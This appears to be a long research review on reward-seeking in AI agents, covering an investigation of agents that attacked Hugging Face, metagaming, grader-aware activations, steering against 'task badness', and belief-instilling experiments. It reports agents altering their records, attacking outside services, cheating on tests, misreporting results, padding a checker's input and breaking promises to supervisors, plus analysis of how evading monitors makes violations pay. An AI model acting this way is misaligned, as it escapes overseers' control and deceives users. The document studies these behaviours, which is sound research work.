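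At least 20% of the agents in METR's transcripts showed clear interest in altering the record of their actions, and at least 96 transcripts contained successful small-scale alterations. But the agents didn't seem interested in hiding their reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could have read. A careful reward-seeker that expected an AI to read its transcript should have worried about this. METR suggests that the agents may have learned in training not to worry, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. If so, their idea of the scorer came partly from habit and not only from reasoning about this test.

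The agents also wrote far more about fooling the scorer than about fooling people, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. This counts against the idea that the agents wanted to look good to the developers, since an agent with that motive would have had more reason to worry about a person reading the transcript than about the scorer. But METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to find signs of deception, which weakens the evidence.

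### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for others. They ran experiments that could destroy their working environment, or left behind programs that would report on the scorer after they had submitted their work. These agents could expect little or no benefit from the results.

An agent that wanted only its own reward should not have taken these risks if it still had a good chance of passing. But in many cases the agents thought they had almost no chance. Once a correct flag appeared in an agent's record, the others called that agent "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to disqualify it. One poisoned agent still had a very large budget for further work, but it agreed to an experiment after reasoning that its "own utility" might already be near zero. If an agent has almost nothing to lose, even a slight wish to help others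 is enough to explain the sacrifice.

The agents recruiting volunteers seem to have understood this. One told a reluctant agent that it was already poisoned, so it would lose no "scoring value" by volunteering, and that the experiment could save hundreds of others. This appeal made sense only if the recruiter thought the volunteer might care about its score. The volunteer wrote that it didn't want to throw away its remaining budget, but decided fairness and the benefit to the group justified the sacrifice. METR was unsure whether the volunteer went through with the experiment.

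Another agent put its own success first. It had proposed leaving programs behind to report on the scorer, and had prepared an ambitious version for its own submission. Just before submitting, it estimated that the experiment could help it in fewer than 5% of cases, while the risk of failure might be over 20%, so it deleted the program.

Other cases are harder to explain if the agents wanted only their own reward. One agent considered whether another agent's success would improve its own score, then offered help because doing so would be altruistic. Agents also shared discoveries freely, often with no obvious benefit to themselves. METR found only a few explicit trades and did not notice agents holding back their own work while using what others had found. Agents with identical tasks often formed teams, which is also evidence against their being the kind of fitness-seeker that wants to outscore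 other attempts at the same task.

If the agents wanted as many tasks as possible marked as passed, sacrificing one hopeless attempt to save hundreds would be reasonable. Wanting to pass only their own tasks explains the sacrifice no better than wanting their own reward. An agent might instead care about reward for every agent running on the same model, since training would adjust the parameters they share. But the reasoning METR published on this point is about peers, fairness and "the collective", and doesn't mention shared training.

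Trained cooperation best fits the way the agents helped each other. Many took on assignments without much thought about whether the work would help with their own task, as we might expect from a model that OpenAI had trained to work with subagents. But some agents weighed the risks, so they weren't acting only out of habit. The evidence fits a mixture of motives better than a single wish for reward. The agents generally seem to have wanted to pass and to have given some weight to their peers, and they became more willing to help when their own chances looked poor.

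The attack looks less calculated than the sacrifices. Agents often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them and only hoped to find something useful. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task. One agent justified continuing partly by noting that its peers were doing the same, and at least one refused to take part. METR found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none did. Training that rewarded exploring and working around obstacles could have produced this behavior even if the agents were not thinking about reward when they joined the attack.

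### Explanations from outside

Willison calls the impossible tasks the instigating factor. They clearly mattered, but they explain only what triggered the cheating. A person given an impossible assignment might report the problem or stop, so we still need to know why the agents cheated instead.

Press accounts of the incident offer both causes and motives. Situational Intelligence's *The inside story on why OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the models as "inadvertently trained to cheat and to communicate with each other". This is a selection explanation, and OpenAI's evidence supports the claim about cheating better than the claim about communicating. The piece then says that the agents attacked Hugging Face to find solutions, which follows OpenAI's account of their motives rather than METR's.

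Hundreds of agents joined in the incident, for a variety of reasons. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* instead describes a single agent that "pursued its objective far beyond what researchers intended", which makes the incident sound like one plan. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI’s HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the agents as forming an organization that "sacrificed their own". This reflects the pressure some recruiters applied, but obscures the differences between agents that volunteered, hesitated or put their own success first.

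In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects to OpenAI's whole explanation, arguing that it wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic. He also criticizes OpenAI's report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning. The lack of quotations weakens the report's claims about what the agents were trying to do, because readers can't check them against the agents' own words. It has little effect on the claims about which behaviors training rewarded, since those rest on rewards and rates.

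*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the start of the Hugging Face incident and found that agents unable to finish a task asked for help on a channel that nobody had assigned to them. Asking for help is not cheating, and agents might do it out of a cooperative habit, a wish to pass or a wish for reward.

*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) tested persistence more directly by giving models unsolvable tasks, with and without a setup that pushed them to keep going. The setup raised rule violations from 38.9% to 68.8% across three open-weight models, and from zero to 27.1% in a commercial model. So pressure to persist can cause violations without further training by reward. This makes the persistence explanation more plausible for the Hugging Face agents, but the hypothesis is that training made those agents persistent, while in the experiment the pressure came from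 the setup. The models may also have read the setup as a sign that finishing mattered more than the rules.

### When breaking a rule pays

In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) argues that the incident resulted from a training process focused on reward. Baum considers agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose reward when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. If violations still earn more on average than compliance after the penalties, training favors them.

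A simple version of the calculation uses the same update rule as the hard-coding example. Let completing the task earn 1, and let the penalty for a detected violation be C. If V is the chance of completing the task by breaking the rule, H the chance of completing it honestly and m the chance that the monitor detects a violation, then the difference in average reward is

(V − H) − m × C

On an impossible task, H is 0. Suppose V is 0.5 and C is 2. Training then discourages violations if the monitor catches more than a quarter of them and reinforces them if it catches fewer. With a detection rate of 40%, the difference is −0.3. If the model learns to avoid the monitor and the rate falls to 10%, the difference becomes +0.3, and training favors violations despite the same penalty. Baum warns that more training can make a model less safe in this way.

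Baum also argues that training can favor treating safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what the developers want. The calculation alone doesn't establish this claim about how a model understands rules, because a model with habits of breaking particular rules in poorly monitored situations could earn the same reward. In the reasoning METR read, agents recognized that the attack was out of bounds and usually continued anyway, which gives the claim some support.

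Training can similarly favor motivated reasoning that leads to a rewarded violation, even if the grader never evaluates the reasoning. An agent that persuades itself that an exception is justified will break the rule and get the reward, while one that reasons more honestly may stop. This could help explain why the agents' ethical doubts so rarely changed what they did, though neither METR nor OpenAI tested this explanation.

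Baum's argument may fit future training better than the training that preceded the incident. In the two OpenAI examples described above, training rewarded the agents for unauthorized behavior, and OpenAI mentions no penalty. If nobody penalized the behavior, a grading error is enough to explain why training strengthened it, without supposing that the agents had learned to evade a monitor. The argument becomes more relevant if developers respond by penalizing whatever their monitors catch.

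Baum expects that alignment training may not solve the problem, because a model could learn to respect safety rules only in situations that resemble that training. After the incident, OpenAI found that its production system prompts and tools could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than 100-fold. This fits Baum's prediction that a model's respect for rules depends on its setting. But OpenAI's production prompt for its coding tool also encourages models to stay within bounds, so a model that follows clear instructions would also make fewer attempts.

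### What METR had proposed to ask

In July 2026, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate an AI system's propensities after an incident. OpenAI later agreed to let METR investigate seven questions, six of which closely matched the proposal. Those six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and how they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether ExploitGym had contributed.

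The agreement left out three other topics from the proposal, including whether the behavior belonged to a broader pattern. If the same model also improvised and broke rules on tasks with no scorer, that would favor trained habits over a wish to pass as the explanation. Several researchers told METR that these models had been creating unauthorized message boards since at least May, which is some evidence of a pattern.

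METR also wanted investigators to ask whether the agents would do something worse in other circumstances. Transcripts of the attack can't show this, because they cover only the choices the agents faced that week. Investigators would need to run the model again with different tasks, instructions and opportunities for harm, but OpenAI had restricted even its own researchers' access to the main model.

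OpenAI has given its own account of how the behavior arose in training and how to address it, but METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. To test them independently, METR would have needed access to the training runs and their rewards, which were outside the scope of its investigation. OpenAI also removed from METR's report some details of how it had trained the research model, to protect its intellectual property.

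## If a model reasons about its grader, is it seeking reward?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote at length about how their scorer worked. A model could think about its grader for more than one reason, just as a student who wonders what the examiner expects may want a high mark or may just be trying to work out what the question means. People who think a model wants reward often point to what it writes about its grader, or to signs of similar thoughts in its internal activity, but both could have another explanation.

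### What models write about graders

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues reported that a monitor reading a model's chain of thought can catch reward hacking. They also found that training a model against such a monitor can teach it to hide its intent. Written reasoning is therefore most useful when developers have not trained on it, and a transcript that shows no intent to hack is weak evidence that the model had none.

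A year later, OpenAI studied how this kind of reasoning develops. It examined checkpoints of o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve capabilities and came before any safety training. OpenAI uses *metagaming* to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario described in the task. In tabletop games, players metagame when they use knowledge from outside the game to choose a move.

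During this stage, the rate at which o3 said it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment evaluations, although OpenAI wasn't training the model on them. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on capability evaluations too. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, because in one scenario metagaming rose while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. These results are good evidence that training strengthened a habit of thinking about graders.

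The model's actions didn't always change with its reasoning. In one scenario, o3 fills in a private survey that will help decide what it can do in a later deployment. It must then give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking. Over training, o3 considered a growing range of ideas about what the grader might reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. If those ideas had consistently pushed it toward one choice, the rate should have changed, though they may have had some influence if their effects canceled out.

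Thinking about oversight can also lead to good behavior. In another scenario, o3 had instructions not to use code for its calculations. It considered using code anyway, reasoned that someone could inspect the conversation, and decided to obey. A model that obeys for this reason might disobey when it thinks nobody can see.

Højmark and colleagues counted reasoning and actions separately in two o3 checkpoints, using evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking. The checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took a final action directed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such an action without writing about the grader. Judging whether an action was directed at the grader requires some interpretation, though less when the model opens a grading script.

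These rates don't measure how common the behavior is in ordinary use. In samples of real traffic from other models, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal conversations with its coding tool, Codex, and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies.

### Four readings of one passage

In the survey scenario, a late o3 checkpoint wrote, "Hence we must decide what to answer to board to maximize final reward." It added "Myself want to pass (complete tasks)" and later "we only care about grade for this conversation". These statements are about as explicit about reward-seeking as a transcript gets. Each of Turner's four readings of such statements can be checked against other evidence about o3.

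The model might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. OpenAI notes that the model used "reward", "grade" and "score" somewhat interchangeably, and the model itself described passing as completing tasks. But loose wording doesn't explain why it also tried to work out which answers would produce the verdict "CORRECT" in a survey of its own views, where the only correct answers are honest ones.

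The model might instead be imitating text about AI. Across five of OpenAI's evaluations, it used the name "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", generally in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. Redwood Research publishes work on AI safety, so this looks like an association the model picked up from its training text. But o3 also used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for oversight outside the scenario, and used them more as training went on, which is harder to explain as imitation of existing text.

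Another comparison counts against imitation as the whole explanation. OpenAI told o3 that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. In a second version, scoring below the threshold would block it. Over training, o3 reasoned more about the evaluation only in the first version, where a high score would block deployment. If o3 were only imitating text about AI tests, this reasoning should have increased in both versions.

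A third possibility is that the model wanted to pass as a means to something else. A model that wanted the upgrades in the survey scenario would also want to pass, though o3's remark that it cared only about the grade is evidence against this. In the version where high scores block deployment, the final o3 took misaligned actions in 10.8% of samples. OpenAI thinks it did so at least partly because of the consequences for its deployment or capabilities. So the same model line may care about a score for different reasons in different scenarios.

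Finally, o3 might have valued the grade for its own sake, which is the most literal reading. But a model could have that aim in one conversation and not in others, and OpenAI picked this passage as an illustration. The passage is strong evidence that o3 connected its answer to a supposed grader, but it doesn't show why the grade mattered. OpenAI writes that the reason for o3's misaligned actions in cases like these "is not directly interpretable" from its chain of thought.

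### The grader as a clue to what the user wants

Turner's list leaves out a more innocent possibility, that a model reasons about the grader to work out what the user wants. Anthropic published several excerpts from the training of Claude Opus 4.8 that fit this reading. In one, an early snapshot of the model was adding a post to a business's scheduling tool and reasoned about whether the grader would look for a hashtag. It reread the user's instructions, which said to keep hashtags out of the post, and concluded that the grader would probably check that there were none. In another, it picked the more readable of two valid ways to define an analytics query.

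A third excerpt is more worrying. The user had asked the model to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. The model speculated that the clock in the grader's environment might be set to an earlier date, and it did not point out the problem. This guess would help the model satisfy a grader with the wrong date, but not a real user.

Anthropic first writes that this trend "may suggest" that Opus 4.8 puts the appearance of success ahead of actual success, and later that the cases "imply" that the early model "conceived of itself" as doing so. The third excerpt gives some support to the first claim. The second claim goes too far, because the model never had to choose between appearing to succeed and actually succeeding in the first two excerpts, and it doesn't describe its own priorities in any of the three.

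Anthropic found reasoning about graders that diverged from the stated task in only about 0.1% of training episodes. It saw no clear cases of similarly overt reasoning in the final model, which also made fewer misleading claims about its work than earlier models. These results are reassuring but limited. Anthropic had another Claude model review the assessment. According to that review, no evaluation specifically tested for training-gaming, and Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements.

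Opus 4.8 has also tried to fool a grader when no training reward was at stake. During internal use, a language model checked whether Opus 4.8 had finished its work and kept sending it back to work because tests were failing. Opus 4.8 read the checking script and found that the checker received only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript. It planned to fill that space with passing output. It had reasoned that the checker was wrong to reject its solution, so fooling the checker may simply have been a way to finish the task.

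A comment on the forum version of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* describes models that persuade themselves that a misaligned action is what the developers actually wanted. A model that cared only about reward would not need to do this. This suggests that the model cares somewhat about what the developers want, although training may also have favored reasoning that excuses such actions.

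*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* objects to the whole idea of metagaming on the grounds that any capable model will reason about where its input came from, so it is unclear what counts as "outside" a scenario. A co-author of OpenAI's study agreed that the concept is loose, but replied that in some cases a model plainly reasons about monitors and rewards that don't appear in its task. That reply is persuasive for those cases, but it doesn't show that such reasoning is a sign of bad motives, and OpenAI doesn't claim that it is.

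The essay also distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". Its author can easily get Claude Opus to acknowledge that a user dislikes work that only looks successful, but finds it nearly impossible to make it stop producing such work. This looks more like a reflex than a plan to please anyone. Thinking about graders could also be a reflex, if training strengthened it along with the actions it usually preceded. The co-author replied by citing the experiment in which Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about their graders. The essay's author already accepted that models can adapt to what they think a grader will reward, so the two mainly disagree about how much of a model's everyday behavior such adaptation explains.

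### Reading a model's activations and changing them

Because a model may not write down everything that affects its choices, researchers also study its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. At each layer of the network, every word or part of a word has a long list of these numbers, h. A *probe* is a simple formula that researchers fit to labeled examples to detect some property from the activations. A linear probe has the form

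score = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. If the score reliably differs between two kinds of text, the activations contain information that distinguishes them.

*Steering* changes the activations while the model runs. Researchers choose a direction u, usually by comparing the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of text, and add some amount of it:

new h = h + α × (length of h) × u

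If u has length 1 and α is −0.25, this subtracts a quarter of the length of h in that direction. The researchers then see whether the model behaves differently.

A probe alone shows only a correlation, because a model might carry information about a grader without using it to decide what to do. If researchers remove the information and the behavior changes, they have evidence that the model was using it.

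Anthropic looked for unspoken thoughts about graders in Opus 4.8, using a tool that translates activations into short text descriptions. It sampled tens of thousands of training episodes, applied the tool at fifty random points in each, and had a Claude model classify the descriptions. In about 5% of episodes, it found signs of grader awareness even though neither the prompt nor Opus 4.8's output mentioned grading. Signs that Opus 4.8 was adapting its behavior to game the grader appeared in only 0.5% of episodes, including some whose prompts mentioned grading.

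If those figures are roughly right, Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader far more often than it tried to exploit one. Anthropic doesn't trust the method to give precise rates, and it thinks 5% may be too low because it checked only a few points in each episode. Both figures are averages over training and may not describe the released model.

Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's grader awareness increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's probes also showed that the model represented easier-to-hack environments differently from harder ones, and that this difference grew over training. But this is a correlation, and the easier-to-hack environments might also have had vaguer instructions or different kinds of task, which a probe could pick up on instead.

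The steering results are stronger evidence. When Anthropic steered Fable 5 against its representation of the grader, the model's training reward fell and its behavior changed, including how it communicated in coding environments. This suggests that the representation affected what the model did and helped it score well.

Removing a model's idea of a grader could lower its score even if the model isn't seeking reward. Suppose a task doesn't say whether a program should return dates as text or as numbers, and the tests accept only text. A model that uses its idea of a grader to think about what tests usually accept will earn more reward than one that can't, whether it is seeking reward or just trying to write a program that works.

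Steering can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the chosen concept. In a separate experiment on Opus 4.8, Anthropic suppressed representations of being evaluated and saw more misaligned behavior. As a control, it also steered with directions taken from pairs of sentences unrelated to evaluation, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. These usually increased misaligned behavior too, but by less, and all the steering made the output somewhat worse. Without such controls, researchers could mistake general damage for the effect of suppressing a particular concept.

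### A task that is going badly

Steering has also linked cheating to an internal state with no obvious connection to graders. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, such as tuning a piano or recovering lost data. None of the stories involved cheating. The researchers took the difference between the models' average activations on the two kinds of story and called this direction task badness. Activation along it rose when a model read that its fix had failed more times, but not when the researchers raised another number in the same message.

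The models were then given coding tasks with contradictory tests, which no honest solution could pass. In one model, Qwen3.6-27B, over the ten turns before it cheated, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the length of the activations. It barely rose in runs where the model didn't cheat. But 73% of those runs at some point reached the level at which the model cheated in other runs, so cheating didn't begin at a fixed level.

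On one task, Qwen cheated 97% of the time. Steering against task badness with α = −0.25 cut this to 39%. The model still identified the tests as impossible, but it tried honest fixes for longer. Steering against a direction for desperation cut cheating only to 64%, and a random direction had no effect. At α = −0.5 the cheating stopped, but mostly because the model often reported that failing tests had passed.

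The results varied between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, steering against task badness reduced cheating, but task badness was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated. In Gemma-4-31B, steering worked on one set of tasks but had no effect on another, where the model didn't seem to classify the shortcut as cheating. In Qwen, the steering doses that worked were about ten times larger than the natural rise, so the natural rise probably accounts for only part of the cheating.

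Task badness and reward-seeking are different kinds of cause, and a model could have both. When honest work keeps failing, a model has a reason to cheat whether its goal is reward or passing the tests. After Qwen cheated, task badness fell almost to its level on solvable tasks. That might mean the model had achieved its goal, or that it had stopped reading failure messages.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues point out that rewarding a model during training for cheating after repeated failures could strengthen the link from failure to cheating. Selection would then explain the cheating without any wish for reward. Researchers could test for this reflex by telling a model that the tests don't count and then steering it toward task badness. If the steering made it cheat more, a wish for reward would be a poor explanation.

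### Models that know about the conflict and cheat anyway

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) used theories from criminology to study cheating in seven models. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. They told the models to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, but also said they would accept the work when all the tests passed. Two Claude models never cheated. The other five cheated in 467 episodes, usually by writing code to fit the faulty test.

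In 97% of those episodes, the model recognized in its reasoning that the test and the specification conflicted, so it hadn't simply overlooked the problem. But it may not have known which side the user would choose. It called its own approach a hack or cheating in only 34% of the episodes. In one episode, DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned that the tests were "the source of truth" because it wasn't allowed to change them.

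Ozer and Nti then added guidance that the specification took priority, that the model should leave the faulty test failing, and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. Cheating fell to zero across 280 episodes. This is strong evidence against a rigid habit of making every test pass. The result fits a model that had misjudged what the user wanted, but also a reward-seeker, because the guidance changed what would count as success.

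The models' reports to the user cast some doubt on the idea that the cheating was an innocent misunderstanding. Kimi K3 at least partly disclosed what it had done in every episode where it cheated. In 82% of its episodes, Gemini 3.6 Flash recognized the conflict but either said nothing about it or described its code as correct. If Gemini thought the user wanted code that fit the faulty test, it had little reason to leave the conflict out of its report. It might have been hiding the cheat, or it might have a habit of writing short, positive reports.

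In 35% of the cheating episodes, the models considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. That is probably an underestimate, since two of the providers release only summaries of their models' reasoning. In some runs, Ozer and Nti also told the models that a human auditor would review every change to a file. When told this, DeepSeek considered detection in 53% of its cheating episodes, up from 18%, and Qwen3.7-Plus did so in 62%, up from 17%. Yet neither model cheated noticeably less. In one episode, Qwen edited a test and reasoned that an auditor would understand why.

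Other models did cheat less when warned about an auditor. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate fell from 97% to 75%, and Kimi's fell from 95% to 43%. These comparisons were exploratory, and the warning may also have been a sign that the user cared about the rules. The models could therefore have cheated less to avoid detection or because they better understood what the user wanted.

A reward-seeker has to represent its grader, so finding such a representation in a model makes reward-seeking more likely. Steering can show that the representation affects the model's behavior. But DeepSeek and Qwen cheated about as much as before even when they thought about detection much more often, and Opus 4.8 sometimes thought about a grader and then did what the user had asked. To say that a model wants reward, we need evidence that it does what it believes the grader rewards even when it believes the user wants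 something else.

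## Can changing a model's beliefs about its grader show what it is after?

A model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader write the same code as long as the grader rewards what users want. Researchers have to make the models believe that the grader rewards something else to tell them apart.

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, measure reward-seeking by how much changing a model's beliefs about what the grader prefers changes its behavior. This measure doesn't depend on the model's chain of thought, but it requires a way to change one belief without changing anything else about the model.

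### A model that read about its grader's faults

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues had already changed a model's beliefs about graders by training it on invented documents about the biases of reward models. They then trained it to exploit those biases. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Their documents described 52 biases. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to health advice that told the user to see a doctor.

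The researchers then trained the model on pairs of its own answers, favoring the ones that exploited more of the biases. They kept five biases out of this stage, but the model exploited those five more often afterward. A specific habit, such as adding chocolate to recipes, can't explain that increase. The model seems to have learned a more general tendency to do what it had read would earn high scores from reward models.

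This result depended on the training method. When the researchers trained the model to imitate the high-scoring answers instead of learning from pairs, it exploited the five held-out biases less often than before. They suspect this training taught the model not to exploit those biases, because some of the answers it imitated didn't exploit them where they could have.

A model like this might follow any preference it reads about, whoever holds it. To check, Sheshadri and colleagues showed the model several news articles, one of which revealed a preference for something like bullet points, and then asked it about an unrelated article. The preference belonged either to a reward model or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. In the version based on Claude Haiku, training widened the gap between how often the model followed reward models' preferences and how often it followed other people's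 by 11 percentage points. In the Llama version, the gap grew only a little, and the ranges of uncertainty largely overlapped. The evidence that the model favored reward models' preferences in particular is therefore reasonable for Haiku and weak for Llama.

The researchers had also deliberately trained the disposition into the model. They generated answers for the training pairs by instructing the model to maximize the reward model's score. The experiment shows that a model can act on what it has learned about graders from documents, but not that ordinary reinforcement learning produces models that do so.

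### Why the researchers didn't just tell the model

The easiest way to change a model's belief about its grader is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues tried this and decided they couldn't rely on it. The model may not believe the statement, or it may recognize the conflict as a test and do what it thinks the testers want. In one version of the experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sided with the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. After the researchers added one line naming the task "subtle_bug", it sided slightly against the grader in both.

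Prompting also gave no consistent sign that o3 became more reward-seeking during training. Højmark and colleagues treat this as evidence against the prompting method, partly because they expected reinforcement learning to increase reward-seeking. That reasoning is somewhat circular, since the increase was one of the things they wanted to test. Their better reasons are that the late o3 checkpoint was worse at following instructions in general, which would make it respond less to anything in a prompt, and that it reasoned more about whether it was in a test. Still, two methods gave conflicting results for the same checkpoints, which is a reason for some caution about the trend.

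Højmark and colleagues preferred *synthetic document finetuning*, further training a model on invented documents to change its beliefs. They first described a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's graders reward a certain coding style. A language model then extracted the individual facts and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, academic papers and company memos. One was a transcript of a staff meeting where OpenAI's leadership presented double quotation marks as a matter of core values. After this training, the model can act on the belief in an ordinary coding task whose prompt doesn't mention a grader.

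The documents describe only what graders and other people prefer. If they also described how an AI responds, a model might copy that behavior. In a separate experiment, Anthropic finetuned models on documents about a fictional Claude whose aim was to maximize reward. A model that starts cheating after reading those may be imitating the character rather than acting on a belief about its grader.

### Why one belief is not enough

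Most of the experiments use three choices of coding style that don't affect whether the code is correct: a list comprehension (which builds a list in a single expression) or a longer for-loop, single or double quotation marks, and code that catches errors and continues or code that stops immediately. A model whose only goal is working code has no reason to prefer either option in each pair.

Suppose the documents teach a model that graders reward list comprehensions, and it starts writing them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users probably like comprehensions too and be writing them for the user. Højmark and colleagues call this inference *belief transfer*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, adds that the documents may simply have made comprehensions more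 salient.

An early version of the experiment failed because of belief transfer. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European Union law requiring list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote list comprehensions. Across the models the researchers tried, behavior shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so they couldn't tell from the shift which party a model had learned to please.

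The remedy was to teach each model two opposed beliefs. In one copy of the model, the grader prefers a feature f, such as comprehensions, and another party prefers the opposite. In a second copy, the preferences are the other way around. If R is the rate at which a copy uses f, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader prefers f, other prefers not-f) − logit R(grader prefers not-f, other prefers f)

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)), also called the log-odds. A positive gap means that the model's behavior moved toward the grader's preference and away from the other party's. Log-odds are useful when a rate is already close to 0% or 100% and can't move much further. A rise from 98% to 99% and a rise from 50% to 67% both roughly double the odds, so they count about equally.

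A simplified model makes it clearer what the subtraction does. Let b be the model's existing leaning toward f in log-odds, g the weight it gives to the grader's preference, and d the weight it gives to the other party's. Then

gap = (b + g − d) − (b − g + d) = 2(g − d)

The existing leaning cancels out, as does any extra salience that both sets of documents give to f. The gap is −2d if the model serves only its users, since g is then zero, and 2g if it serves only the grader, since d is then zero. The two models that wrote identical code at the start now move in opposite directions, whereas with a single belief both could have moved toward the grader's style.

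A gap near zero is ambiguous, because the model may ignore both parties or give them equal weight. Højmark and colleagues therefore compared every pair of four parties: the grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law. They included the law as a control because they expected it to matter least to a model writing code.

### Trying the method on models with known aims

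No one knows in advance whom an ordinary model is trying to please, so a measurement of this can't be checked directly. The researchers therefore trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. They gave the model tasks in which the three parties wanted different things, told it whom to favor, and kept only the attempts that favored that party. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing the chosen party looked like its own aim, and trained on the results.

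On short Python tasks, the measurement identified the right party for all three models. For instance, one copy of the grader-pleasing model believed that the grader wanted comprehensions and users wanted loops, while another believed the reverse. Their use of comprehensions differed by 81 percentage points. The grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models also gave the expected results on three other coding evaluations.

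On those three evaluations, however, the user-pleasing model's average gap between users and the grader was close to zero and leaned slightly toward the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model, not the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader, so training it to please users had to overcome an existing tendency and seems to have worked less well. When asked directly whom it tried to please, the user-pleasing model named users 82% of the time, while the other two named their own targets 99% and 94% of the time. Compared with the original model, the user-pleasing model's gap had still moved toward users on all four evaluations.

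This explanation is plausible, but the researchers offered it after seeing the result, and a method biased toward graders would produce much the same result. A positive gap in a single model is therefore weaker evidence than a gap that grows between two versions of one model. A constant bias toward the grader would affect both versions, so it couldn't explain the growth.

### How o3 changed during training

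Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. These came before any safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of parties, every style and both directions. They then measured the style of the code the copies wrote in 14 evaluations.

Averaged over the evaluations, the grader's advantage over users, OpenAI's leadership and the EU law grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, with an estimated probability of over 99.9% in each case. Gaps within pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little. We would have no reason to expect this difference if later checkpoints had just become more willing to follow anyone they had read about.

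The growth was clear on the short Python tasks but not on a set of longer programming exercises, where the probability of an increase was between 60% and 81%. In an evaluation that mixed coding with ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users more likely shrank than grew. Højmark and colleagues don't know why the results varied, though they suggest that models may recall the documents less often in some settings.

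### When the grader wants a lie

A preference for the grader's quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers also tested whether the same sensitivity affects honesty. They wrote documents about tasks blocked by a constraint, where an agent could either secretly break the constraint and finish or admit that it had failed. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

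They then gave the copies a coding task that required a file-editing tool. To get permission for the tool, each copy had to promise a supervisor never to use it, so it could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 0.75 |
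| Late | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

The percentages come from Højmark and colleagues. The gaps in the last column are our calculation, from the same formula with promise-breaking as the feature:

late: ln(0.87 / 0.13) − ln(0.09 / 0.91) ≈ 1.901 + 2.314 ≈ 4.2

early: ln(0.40 / 0.60) − ln(0.24 / 0.76) ≈ −0.405 + 1.153 ≈ 0.75

The change of belief multiplied the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise by about 2, and the late checkpoint's by about 68. In another evaluation, where the model had to falsify a regulatory report or face bad consequences, the change again had little effect on the early checkpoint's behavior and a large effect on the late checkpoint's.

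The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so that figure doesn't show that it learned to lie because its grader wanted lies. The large change came from the opposite belief, which made the model mostly honest. Perhaps the late checkpoint already assumed that its grader rewarded finishing, so documents saying so had little effect. Højmark and colleagues suspect instead that documents about honesty make a model more honest whatever they teach it about the grader. The early checkpoint's results support this explanation, since both sets of documents pushed its rate of promise-breaking well below where it started. Under either explanation, the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted.

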